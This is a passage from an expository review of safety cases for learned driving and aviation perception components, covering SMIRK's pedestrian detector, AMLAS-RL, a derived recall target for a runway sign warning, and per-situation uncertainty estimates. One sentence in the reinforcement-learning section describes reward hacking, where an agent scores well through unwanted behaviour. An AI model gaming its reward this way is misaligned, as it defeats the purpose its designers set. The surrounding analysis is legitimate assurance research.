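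To guard against missed pedestrians, the component is required to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away. SMIRK's ODD is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. At that speed the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the numerical requirements apply within 80 metres.

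Those requirements include an accuracy of at least 93% within 80 metres and a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres. The 93% comes from the York example. Borg and colleagues used a feasibility study and later the braking tests to check whether the figure was workable, but they did not derive it from a tolerable collision rate, as an aviation safety assessment would require. The safety case can therefore show that SMIRK reaches 93%, but not how safe a car with a 93% detector is.

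A matrix in the SMIRK paper links each model requirement to the data requirements that support it. The only data requirement it marks for the miss-rate limit is that the images must represent all types of pedestrian in the ODD. The simulator's catalogue had eight figures: six adults in everyday or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Scripts put each figure through 616 scenarios, in which it walked or ran in front of a parked car at varying speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as objects that must not trigger the brakes.

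Borg and colleagues then divided the figures between three datasets, so that no person appeared in more than one:

- Development data: a casually dressed man, a business-casual woman, a businessman and the cylinder.
- Internal test data (139,526 images): a casually dressed woman, a business-casual man, the sphere and the cone.
- Verification data (208,884 images): a businesswoman, the boy, the road worker, the cube and the pyramid.

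This split makes the verification test harder, because the model has never seen the figures in it. But the development data contain no children or road workers, so they do not meet the completeness requirement by themselves, although the three datasets together do. Under AMLAS, teams should show that each of the three datasets meets the data requirements. With only eight figures, the team could not have both complete development data and a test on unfamiliar figures.

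### Results on the verification data

SMIRK's component has two trained models. The detector is a standard network called YOLOv5. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds images less accurately when they don't resemble its training data, so SMIRK does not brake for an object when the rebuilding error is large. The verification team measured the detector's performance with and without this check.

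| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% as tested (1% as written) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

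The pedestrian detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives. Adding the anomaly detector corrects this, but it increases the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement.

That conclusion is wrong for the requirement on runs of images, at least as the team wrote it. The requirement allows the component to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, but the measured figure was 2.3%. The test report uses a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. The detector alone would have met either limit.

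The miss counts for each type of pedestrian reveal a further problem. Borg and colleagues looked closely at children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and showed that the limits still hold for them. The road worker is the only adult man in the verification data. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, but the detector and anomaly detector together missed him in 2,600. For the businesswoman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. Almost all of the worker's misses were within 50 metres, where he should appear in about 29,000 images if the three types of pedestrian share the data equally, as the scripts imply. His miss rate at that range would then be about 9%, above the limit of 7%.

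Borg and colleagues do not report this figure, and the limit formally applies to all pedestrians together. However, another SMIRK requirement is that the component identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". The likely cause is the development data. The anomaly detector learned what people look like from three adults in ordinary or business clothes, so it probably treated a man in work clothes as a non-pedestrian. Under the completeness requirement, the data should have included every type of pedestrian. This is where the link from model requirement to data broke, which anyone can check because the project published its datasets and counts.

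The detector's own weakness was people partly outside the image as they entered or left the camera's view. It missed 165 of the 1,031 such images in the verification data. Its misses within 50 metres also total 165, so they are probably the same images. Adding the anomaly detector lowered recall for this group to 78%, but the group is only 0.5% of the data and hardly affects the average. SMIRK has a data requirement for partial views of pedestrians, but the matrix does not link it to the miss-rate limit, so an auditor who started from the limit would not find it.

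### Back up to the brakes

For stage 6 the team put the component into the simulated car. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, starting point and direction, and the car's distance and speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They picked 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values, such as a child with a fast car. They chose another 13 with basic shapes in the same way, then ran all 38 again with small random changes.

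SMIRK started to brake at the earliest possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, and it never braked for a shape. Two of the pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian began 15 metres from a car driving at 11 metres per second, and the car had slowed to 3.11 metres per second when it hit. In the other, the pedestrian ran from 20 metres away towards a car driving at 16 metres per second, and the car hit at 15.99 metres per second. The car had about a second before this collision, long enough for firm braking to cut several metres per second from its speed. Borg and colleagues write that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed" in this scenario but do not explain why the brakes had so little effect.

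Both collisions count as passes because SMIRK is required only to start braking, not to avoid the pedestrian. No brake could have prevented every collision at such short distances. But a car can meet this requirement and still hit someone at 58 km/h, so the requirement itself needs validation, since verification can only confirm that the brakes were applied.

The braking tests also could not have answered the question about the road worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four random variants, and SMIRK braked each time. Even if SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, all eight runs would succeed almost half the time. In practice, errors may do more harm than if they were independent, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the anomaly detector wrongly rejects a person in one image, SMIRK will not brake for that person in any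 later image.

### Lessons from the project

Synthetic data needs deliberately planned negative examples, the images that teach a model what is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road records dogs, bins and signposts as a matter of course, but a simulator shows only what someone has scripted. About 2% of SMIRK's development images contained no pedestrian, and most of those showed an empty road. Borg and colleagues had to add images of the cylinder before the model could tell people from basic shapes. The evidence against ghost braking therefore covers only a few geometric solids. Borg and colleagues regard how to specify negative examples in synthetic data as an open question, and SMIRK's matrix shows how easily such examples are overlooked. It has 19 columns for the 20 data requirements, and the missing one is the requirement to include both positive and negative examples.

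Object-detection scores also confused the team. The evaluation counts a box with an IoU below 0.5 as a false positive, even if it contains part of a real pedestrian for whom the car should brake. About half of the detector's 330 false positives in the verification data were children with badly fitting boxes. Team members asked how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on the scores, and now reserve "ghost braking" for errors by the whole system. The 94.4% in their results table for pedestrians found can also mislead, because it divides by all images within 80 metres, including those with no pedestrian. Dividing only by the images that contain one, as recall requires, gives 98%.

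The third lesson is about choosing among the many versions of a model that training produces. A formula called a fitness function decides which one to keep. YOLOv5's standard formula gives 90% of the weight to a score averaged over increasingly strict IoU thresholds and 10% to the score at a threshold of 0.5. Borg and colleagues used only the score at 0.5, because a simple measure is easier to explain to an assessor. With this formula, a loosely placed box that meets the threshold counts as much as a tight one. Neither formula gives extra weight to children or to people close to the car, although a team could add terms for these.

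The confidence threshold, above which the detector reports a pedestrian, involves a similar trade-off. The team set it at 0.448 to keep false positives within the limit on the development data, but the detector exceeded the limit on the other two datasets, which contained unfamiliar shapes. An auditor who reads only the final recall would not learn that it depended on a decision about how many false positives to accept.

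### Where the method relies on its users

The top-level argument in AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system safety requirements allocated to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves much of the risk outside the method. If Uber had applied AMLAS to the classifier in its Tempe car, the team could have built a thorough argument about labels while the rest of the software kept discarding an object's history whenever its label changed.

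The method partly protects against this by requiring a safety analysis of the model's outputs, with any new failure modes fed back into the system-level assessment. Hawkins and colleagues also advise that the system requirements state the acceptable level of risk. SMIRK's single requirement does not include this figure, and it cannot be worked out from the rest of the safety case.

AMLAS also does not say how much evidence is enough. Its templates repeatedly require "sufficient" data, tests or monitoring, and leave the team to justify its judgement. In an example about recognising road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination and ask the team to explain why the gaps do not matter, but they set no threshold for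 a good explanation.

Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulators to set risk targets, since a method meant for cancer screening as well as cars can hardly set one number for everything. For road vehicles, standards such as ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 give some further direction. Without a target, however, an assessor has little basis for rejecting a weak case. SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian runs, including the random variants. Those runs were not a random sample of real encounters, but even if they had been, 50 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%. Borg and colleagues judged their own evidence sufficient, with help from the project's reviewers and the journal's referees.

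The argument also depends on the driver. When the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK does nothing and leaves the driver in control, which Borg and colleagues describe as the acceptable response. This is easier to defend here than in Tempe because SMIRK's driver is actively driving. But participants in the hazard workshop assumed that drivers can easily compensate for a missed pedestrian, and the simulator tests did not examine that assumption.

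The project was open, but its trace still had gaps. Borg and colleagues report that the industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. They accept that this weakens the work. The simulator also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, so the braking results might differ with more realistic radar.

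### When there is no fixed dataset

Teams have since written safety cases for other learned driving components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists one for the trajectory prediction in Baidu's open-source Apollo system and one for Quanser autonomous vehicles that use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The agent's own actions determine which situations it meets, so its training data do not exist before training, and a team cannot inspect them in advance or split them into three parts.

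In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the method as AMLAS-RL. They work at York, and Hawkins is a co-author, so this is not an independent test. The main change is in stage 3, where a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three datasets. The four data properties now apply largely to the simulator. Its physics must be accurate, its situations must cover the operating environment, and its simulated sensors must resemble the real ones. Balance now depends on how the training plan makes the agent explore and, where necessary, return to situations.

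Stage 2 also changes because nobody can list the correct action for every situation. Working that out is the agent's task, so the team has to judge sequences of behaviour instead. When the agent controls the whole vehicle, its requirements are nearly the same as the system's. Fewer steps then connect the system's requirements to the model's, but engineers have no intermediate quantity, such as recall, to help them find the cause of a failure.

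The worked example is a simulated delivery robot that must reach a destination before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the destination 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.56% of missions. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar results. The team then ran 250 trials in which the robot started close to an obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the robot fails two requirements in this situation and advise the developers to return to stage 3.

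The targeted trials were a good idea because random placement rarely produces difficult starts. The 60.2% success rate from 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, so the developers had not shown that the robot met the 60% minimum. The 57.6% from 250 trials does not clearly show a failure either. The requirement also demands that the robot stay under 20 steps on every mission, and an average of 15.94 steps cannot show that it did.

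The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the robot and used a program to check the requirements against it. AMLAS allows this approach as long as the team justifies the translation into formulas. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require the robot to collide in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the text, but it shows why an auditor should check the translation as well as the result.

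Imrie and colleagues leave one difficulty for future work. In AMLAS-RL, the developers design the reward in stage 4, after the team has settled the data requirements in stage 3. But the reward influences which situations the agent explores, and therefore whether its experience is complete and balanced. A poor reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well through unwanted behavior, such as always driving in reverse. In SMIRK, an auditor could link a missed road worker to the figures in the development data because those data were fixed. With reinforcement learning, the auditor would also need a record of what the agent experienced during training and the reward that influenced it.

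## From a failure probability to a recall target: an aircraft braking aid

SMIRK's team borrowed its 93% target, but aviation engineers usually start by deciding how often a failure may happen, then divide that allowance among the parts of the aircraft. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (2025), who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, extends this method to a trained model. He derives a recall target and a number of test images from a permitted failure probability. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a part of the airport that is closed to them. The derivation involves no trained detector or test results, but a reader can check nearly every step.

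### How often the warning may fail

No Entry signs mark the closed areas. The aircraft's forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, a neural network checks each frame for the sign, and a simple rule determines whether enough frames contain one. If they do, a controller sends a warning to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning. Pilots still have to watch for the signs themselves, so the system is a backup in case they are distracted.

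Aviation engineers treat hardware and software failures differently. Hardware fails at random, so they give it a quantitative safety objective. A software fault produces the same wrong result whenever the same input recurs, so they set no failure rate for software and instead assign it a design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Both the objective and the level depend on how bad a failure would be. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, shows how the level changes with the system's role. A runway sign reader needs only level D if it announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge, level C if it can also trigger emergency stops, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis autonomously.

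Pai expects regulators to require both a level and an objective for learned components. He points out that current European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirement from an objective.

He takes the system and its figures from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They rated a failed warning as minor, the category for effects such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. Guidance for small aircraft allows minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

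To divide this allowance, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works down through the failures that could cause it. Pai's tree starts with a malfunction of the warning, which could be caused by a faulty cockpit indication, random hardware failures or a malfunction of the controller. The controller can malfunction because the learned component confirms a sign that is not there or fails to confirm one that is. By convention, the tree leaves out errors in ordinary software.

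The 2024 study allotted missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight, about a tenth of what the hourly limit permits over the study's assumed average flight of four hours. The study also assumed two No Entry signs per flight, and halving the figure gives an objective of 2 in 10,000. Pai states this objective per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs in effect makes it a limit for each sign, which is how his calculation uses it.

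Pai keeps these figures but corrects the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had classed a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, as if the equipment had stopped working. Equipment that has not broken down can also fail to warn, so a missing warning belongs under malfunction.

Putting a neural network in a fault tree is unconventional because the recommended practice reserves the tree's lowest level for hardware failures. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so it does not fail at random. Pai replies that the images arrive at random. If the network is wrong on 10% of the images it processes in service, an image drawn at random from them has a 10% chance of producing an error. This is a sound definition of a failure probability, but the probability then depends on both the network and its operating conditions. If the aircraft moves to foggier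 airports, the probability changes even though the network's weights stay the same.

Pai also assumes that the camera works, that no other object resembles a No Entry sign, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that the pre-processing adds nothing harmful. He considers only taxiing with a sign present, so the network can miss a sign but cannot raise a false alarm. He therefore assigns the learned component's whole allowance to missed signs. He acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

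### Six detections in twelve frames

The decision rule looks at 12 frames. Pai does not repeat the reasoning behind that number, but it roughly follows from the figures he lists. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must work from 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign, which is 12 frames at ten frames a second.

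The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 frames, in any order. The component therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven frames or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one frame, and each frame is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of missing the sign:

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

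Each term is the chance of exactly $i$ misses. The factor $p^i$ is the chance that $i$ particular frames all miss, and $(1-p)^{12-i}$ is the chance that the remaining frames all succeed. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which frames miss. Two of Pai's equations misprint the last exponent as $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of frames, but his general formula has the correct $n-i$. Using the misprinted exponent would roughly halve the result below.

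With a miss rate of 0.1 per frame, the chance of exactly seven misses is $792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5$, or 4.7 in 100,000. Eight or more misses add 0.3 in 100,000, for a total of 5 in 100,000, which is a quarter of the objective. With a miss rate of 0.124, the total is 2.0 in 10,000, which only just meets the objective.

The number of detections required strongly affects how good the network has to be. Solving the same formula for three versions of the rule gives these limits:

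| Detections needed in 12 frames | Highest miss rate per frame that meets the objective | Lowest recall per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.828 |

Pai reads slightly looser limits from a graph, 0.087 for seven detections and 0.177 for five. He chooses six and sets the permitted miss rate at 0.1, which leaves a margin below 0.124. The formula gives no reason to choose six over five. Requiring fewer detections would always look better here, because the analysis excludes false detections, which would then be more likely to trigger a warning.

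Pai also sets a limit, the tolerable miss ratio, on the proportion of frames missed in a single sequence. He adds one standard deviation (about 1.04) to the average number of misses in 12 frames (1.2) and divides by 12 to get 0.187. This limit is hard to reconcile with the other requirements. Three misses in 12 frames (0.25) exceed it, and a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more frames in about 11% of sequences, though the component would still confirm nearly all of those signs. A network that meets the safety objective would fail if the limit applied to every sequence.

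### The looser limit of 2024

According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a more generous limit, a miss rate of 0.19. They required five detections and used a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur over very many opportunities. They acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. The Poisson distribution is only approximate here because there are just twelve frames and a miss in one frame out of five is not rare. It even gives a small probability to 13 misses in 12 frames.

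However, the choice of distribution does not obviously explain the difference. With a miss rate of 0.19 and a requirement of five detections, the binomial formula gives a 4.0 in 10,000 chance of missing the sign. That is twice the objective and equals the allowance per flight before it is halved for two signs. A Poisson count of misses with the same average gives a higher chance, about 2.5 in 1,000. Used in this way, the Poisson model would have led to a stricter limit, so the looser one may come from the objective used in the calculation. One team set a recall target of 81% for the system and another set 90% for the same system. An auditor who sees only the final target cannot tell whether it reflects a safer design or a different assumption, so the assurance argument should include the calculation as well as the target.

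### From the target to a test set

So far the miss rate $p$ is the rate in service, which nobody can measure in advance. A model's expected error on inputs from the conditions of use is called its generalisation error. Pai measures error with a loss function, a rule that scores each answer, giving 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The average score is then the share of wrong answers, so the generalisation error equals the probability of failure. Every image in his analysis contains a sign, so a wrong answer is always a miss.

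This step equates the safety engineer's limit on failures per frame with the machine-learning engineer's limit on generalisation error, so both are 0.124. Pai then turns that limit into a measurable requirement: on a test set, the network must miss at most 10% of signs, which means a recall of at least 0.9. The margin between 0.1 in the test and 0.124 in service allows for the difference between a sample and the real world.

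The size of the sample determines how large that difference is likely to be. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. It holds for any distribution of inputs. If the estimate may be wrong by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $\delta$, the number of samples $\eta$ must satisfy

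$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets the tolerance at half the gap, 0.012, so a network with a measured miss rate of 0.1 should have a true rate of no more than 0.112. At that rate the component would miss about 1 sign in 10,000, which is half the objective. He sets $\delta$ at one in 1,000. This requires $\ln 2000 / (2 \times 0.012^2)$, or 26,393 samples. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of samples.

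Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than other methods because it assumes so little about the data. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need just under 7,000 samples with a miss rate near 0.1 and the same tolerance and confidence.

Pai's choice of $\delta$ is less well founded. He sets it in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, which limits the chance that an aircraft gets no warning. But $\delta$ is the chance that the test result is misleading, and he gives no reason in the derivation why it should depend on the safety objective.

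Pai also suggests using the formula to size the training set, but the inequality in this form applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the samples, as with a proper test set. Training chooses weights to fit the training data, so a bound for that data must also account for all the models that training could have selected, and the printed formula has no term for this.

The 26,393 test images must also be representative and independent. To be representative, they must show each kind of weather, light and airport as often as it will appear in service. Independence limits how many images can come from the same approach. Twelve frames from one approach to one sign show almost the same scene, so taking twelve from each of 2,200 approaches would yield enough images but far less evidence than the formula assumes.

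### When the frames of one sign fail together

The six-in-12 rule has the same problem. Misses that share a cause, such as glare on the sign, tend to occur together, as with the pedestrian at dusk.

In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in all 12 frames or misses it in all 12. With a recall of 0.9, it would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective. In a milder case, 2% of signs are dirty or backlit and the network misses them in 80% of frames, while it misses the other 98% of signs in only 8.6% of frames. The overall miss rate per frame is still 0.1. Even if the misses within each group are independent, the component fails to confirm about 98% of the dirty or backlit signs, or roughly one sign in 50 overall, which is about 100 times the objective.

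Frame-level testing has little chance of revealing a smaller group. If the network always failed on one sign in 5,000, those failures would use up the entire objective. Yet they would lower recall by only 0.0002, and the tolerance in the sample-size calculation is 60 times that.

Correlation can also make the recall target too strict. A network that missed exactly five frames in every approach would have a recall of 58%, but the component would never fail to confirm a sign. When frames depend on each other, a recall of 0.9 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the objective.

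Pai concedes that the independence assumption does not hold. He uses the binomial model to set requirements and rules out using it to verify them. Engineers must instead check the finished component against all ten requirements with realistic, correlated sequences. One of the ten is the objective itself, that the component's probability of missing a sign is less than 2 in 10,000.

This answers the objection, but it limits how the recall target can be used. Pai also argues that random failure lies between the best and worst cases of consistent failure, so any network verified against his requirements will meet the objective. That is true only because the objective is itself one of the requirements. A network that met only the recall requirement could still miss one sign in ten. The target helps a team decide during development whether to aim for roughly 70% or 90% recall, but it cannot replace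 a test of the whole component.

Such a test would count encounters with signs instead of frames. To support a limit of 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a component that makes no mistakes would need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0002)} \approx 15{,}000$$

independent encounters. The formula finds the number at which a component that only just violated the objective would have a 5% chance of getting through without a miss. One miss during the test would raise the requirement to about 23,700.

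Components that meet the requirement would often fail this test. If the frames were independent and the miss rate were 0.1, the component would miss 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the allowed rate, but it would still have a 53% chance of at least one miss in 15,000 encounters. A team that expects to pass must therefore plan a larger trial or build a considerably better component.

At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters would take 7,500 flights. Fifty aircraft making three flights a day could collect them in 50 days, with the system running silently and recording what it would have done. But aircraft return to the same airports and pass the same signs, so there would be fewer independent encounters. This is also a minor failure, the easiest kind to test for, and a stricter objective of 2 in 10 million would need 15 million encounters.

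Engineers can also specify what the component must achieve over a period of time instead of setting a requirement per frame. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) gives examples from an aviation case supplied by its industrial partner, RTRC. One requires a detector to notice an aircraft or vehicle intruding on a runway within 10 time units with a probability above 99.99%. Another requires a runway detector, once accurate, to stay accurate for 10 time units with a probability above 99%. The researchers expressed all 21 of RTRC's requirements in FRET, a tool that translates structured English into formulas, and RTRC used the formulas to analyse its own probabilistic model of the system. A requirement in this form stays correct however strongly the frames depend on each other, but the model still needs realistic figures for how errors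 persist from frame to frame, which only recorded sequences can supply.

### Contracts that include the uncertainty

Pai's objective is an average over all taxi operations. If 1% of them took place in fog, the component could miss one sign in 50 in fog and still meet the objective, provided it never failed in other weather. Meeting the objective therefore would not assure a crew that the component is reliable in fog. Pedestrian detection researchers have tried to make such conditions explicit.

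One of their tools is the assume-guarantee contract, which states the conditions a component requires of its surroundings and what it guarantees when those conditions hold. Pai's list of simplifications could serve as the assumptions of such a contract, with the objective of 2 in 10,000 as the guarantee. An auditor would then know where a violated assumption, such as a nearby advertisement that looks like a No Entry sign, fits in the argument.

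Guarantees against false positives and against missed objects need different kinds of support. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that a filter after the network can often catch false positives, so designers can accept more of them in order to miss fewer objects. There may be no effective safeguard against missed objects during operation, so preventing them depends more on design and testing. The rule of six detections is a filter that removes isolated false detections, but it cannot recover a sign that the network never detected.

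A contract needs a measured value to show that the guarantee holds, but a measured recall is only an estimate. Herd and Burton, in *Can You Trust Your ML Metrics?* (2024), argue that a single figure gives only a partial and indirect picture of the risk, and that the size of the test set and the model's calibration also matter. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A blog post from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where both worked, describes their example, in which the conservative estimate for a measured recall of 98% is 96% after allowing for measurement uncertainty and about 95% after also including calibration. In Pai's calculation, a similar three-point drop would reduce a recall of 0.9 to 0.87, just below the 0.876 that the objective requires.

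*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) applies this reasoning to safety requirements. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculation in which an opinion has three parts that add up to one: belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Burton and Zacchi, 2024) expresses the contracts in the same logic. Pai criticises Burton and colleagues for proposing their evaluation as a way to find suitable target values without explaining how to derive them. His own method derives a target but treats the miss rate as a single constant.

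### A separate estimate for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as a rainy night or a clear day, and give each one its own guarantee. The method starts with nearly complete uncertainty and updates the guarantee as test or field results arrive. In each situation, engineers count the objects found, $r$, and the objects missed, $s$. Belief is $r/(r+s+2)$, disbelief is $s/(r+s+2)$, and uncertainty is $2/(r+s+2)$. The 2 is a conventional weight. With it, a few observations leave a lot of uncertainty and thousands leave almost none. The expected recall is belief plus half the uncertainty if engineers have no prior reason to expect success or failure.

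Herd and colleagues tested this on YOLOv12, a newer relative of SMIRK's detector, and BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
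| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 is a poor guide to recall in fog at dawn. The data for fog at dawn cover only 22 people, and the 95% range for recall runs from roughly 10% to 44%. Even the upper end is well below the recall on a clear day, so the weakness is probably real. Herd and colleagues place this situation among those where recall appears adequate but the uncertainty is high, which is hard to reconcile with an expected recall of 0.25. It needs a better detector or a narrower ODD, as well as more data.

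They also combine the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this estimate has the same expected recall as the pooled one but 21 times as much uncertainty. The expected recalls match because the weights come from the same images as the counts, not from the places where a vehicle will drive.

To test the method, Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but remained uncertain for the rare situations. Because the method always received the correct situation as input, this shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

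A real system may be unsure about the weather. If it puts the probability of rain at 80%, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry one. Misjudged weather can do more harm than Herd and colleagues suggest. They moved results from clear days into the foggy category and report that the uncertainty rose as they moved more. Their formula implies the reverse. Moving 5% of the clear-day results would add about 212 observations to the 22 from fog. The expected recall in fog would rise from 0.25 to about 0.61, and the uncertainty would fall to a tenth of its earlier value. Mislabelling a small share of images could therefore make the system look better and more thoroughly tested in fog, its worst condition, than it is.

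The prior also matters when data are scarce. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raises the estimate for fog from 0.22 to 0.28 but hardly changes the estimate for clear days. In the most extreme case, the test set contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Plain recall would be 0%, whereas CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which sensibly reflects the lack of evidence.

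Independence is also a problem within each situation, because the method treats every person as a separate trial even though people in the same image share its light and fog. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. If they do, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Herd and colleagues also note that a missed person close to the car counts the same as one far away, and that old results keep their full weight even after performance has drifted. They tested one component at a time and leave for later work how a detector's guarantee would feed into a planner's contract. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network to adjust confidence in an automated parking system's detector to the current conditions.

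Dividing the data also leaves less evidence for each part. If an airline sorted its encounters with No Entry signs by five kinds of weather, four times of day and ten airports, it would have 200 situations, and the 15,000 encounters that support the overall objective would leave 75 for each if spread evenly. With no misses in 75 encounters, the airline could conclude with 95% confidence only that the component misses fewer than about 4% of signs in that situation, a limit 200 times the objective. Sorting also requires a record of the conditions in every image, which the runway sign project kept when it traced its images to data requirements.

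## Tagging every image to a requirement: the runway sign classifier

An airline can sort a detector's results by weather or airport only if somebody recorded the weather and airport for every image. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center kept such a record for the Runway Sign Classifier, a research system that finds and classifies airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the level C version, which can warn the crew or brake the aircraft, for instance when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance. An earlier paper, *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), covers the level D version, which only reads signs out to the pilot. The team chose the figures in its system requirements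 arbitrarily and was not working on an aircraft project, so the trace from images to requirements matters more here than the classifier's scores.

### Datasets in the place of requirements

DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, calls for system requirements to be refined into high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. For a learned detector, Dmitriev and colleagues put the datasets at the high level, because the examples determine how the network will behave. They put the trained network at the low level, because it is the design from which tools generate the code.

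DO-178C requires teams to check high-level requirements for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the system requirements, so the same checks now apply to images and labels. The 2022 work shows why these checks are needed. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the images used for tuning, and the team reviewed each failure. The most common causes were too few training images for some condition and simulator set-up errors that misplaced the labelled boxes. In a conventional project, these problems would be a missing requirement and a wrong one. The team corrected them and increased its simulated images from 100 to 500. Average precision then exceeded 99% on test images that included about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

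The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A script captured airport signs from varying viewpoints, and the team split the images at random, so the same sign could appear in both the training and the test data. SMIRK's team avoided this by keeping each pedestrian figure in one dataset. The requirement also defines precision as correct detections divided by the number of signs present, which is recall. That formula does not penalize a detector for reporting signs on empty taxiways, although a separate set of abnormal test images did include scenes without signs.

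### Conditions, tags and links

For the 2023 version, the team turned the operating conditions into written data requirements. Each one requires the datasets to contain sign images captured under the listed conditions. The last column below gives the number of images linked to each value in the team's published traceability matrix, which covers 552 images.

| Condition | Values the data must include | Images linked |
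|---|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego | No row, 218, 48 |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog | 228, 108, 48, 96 |
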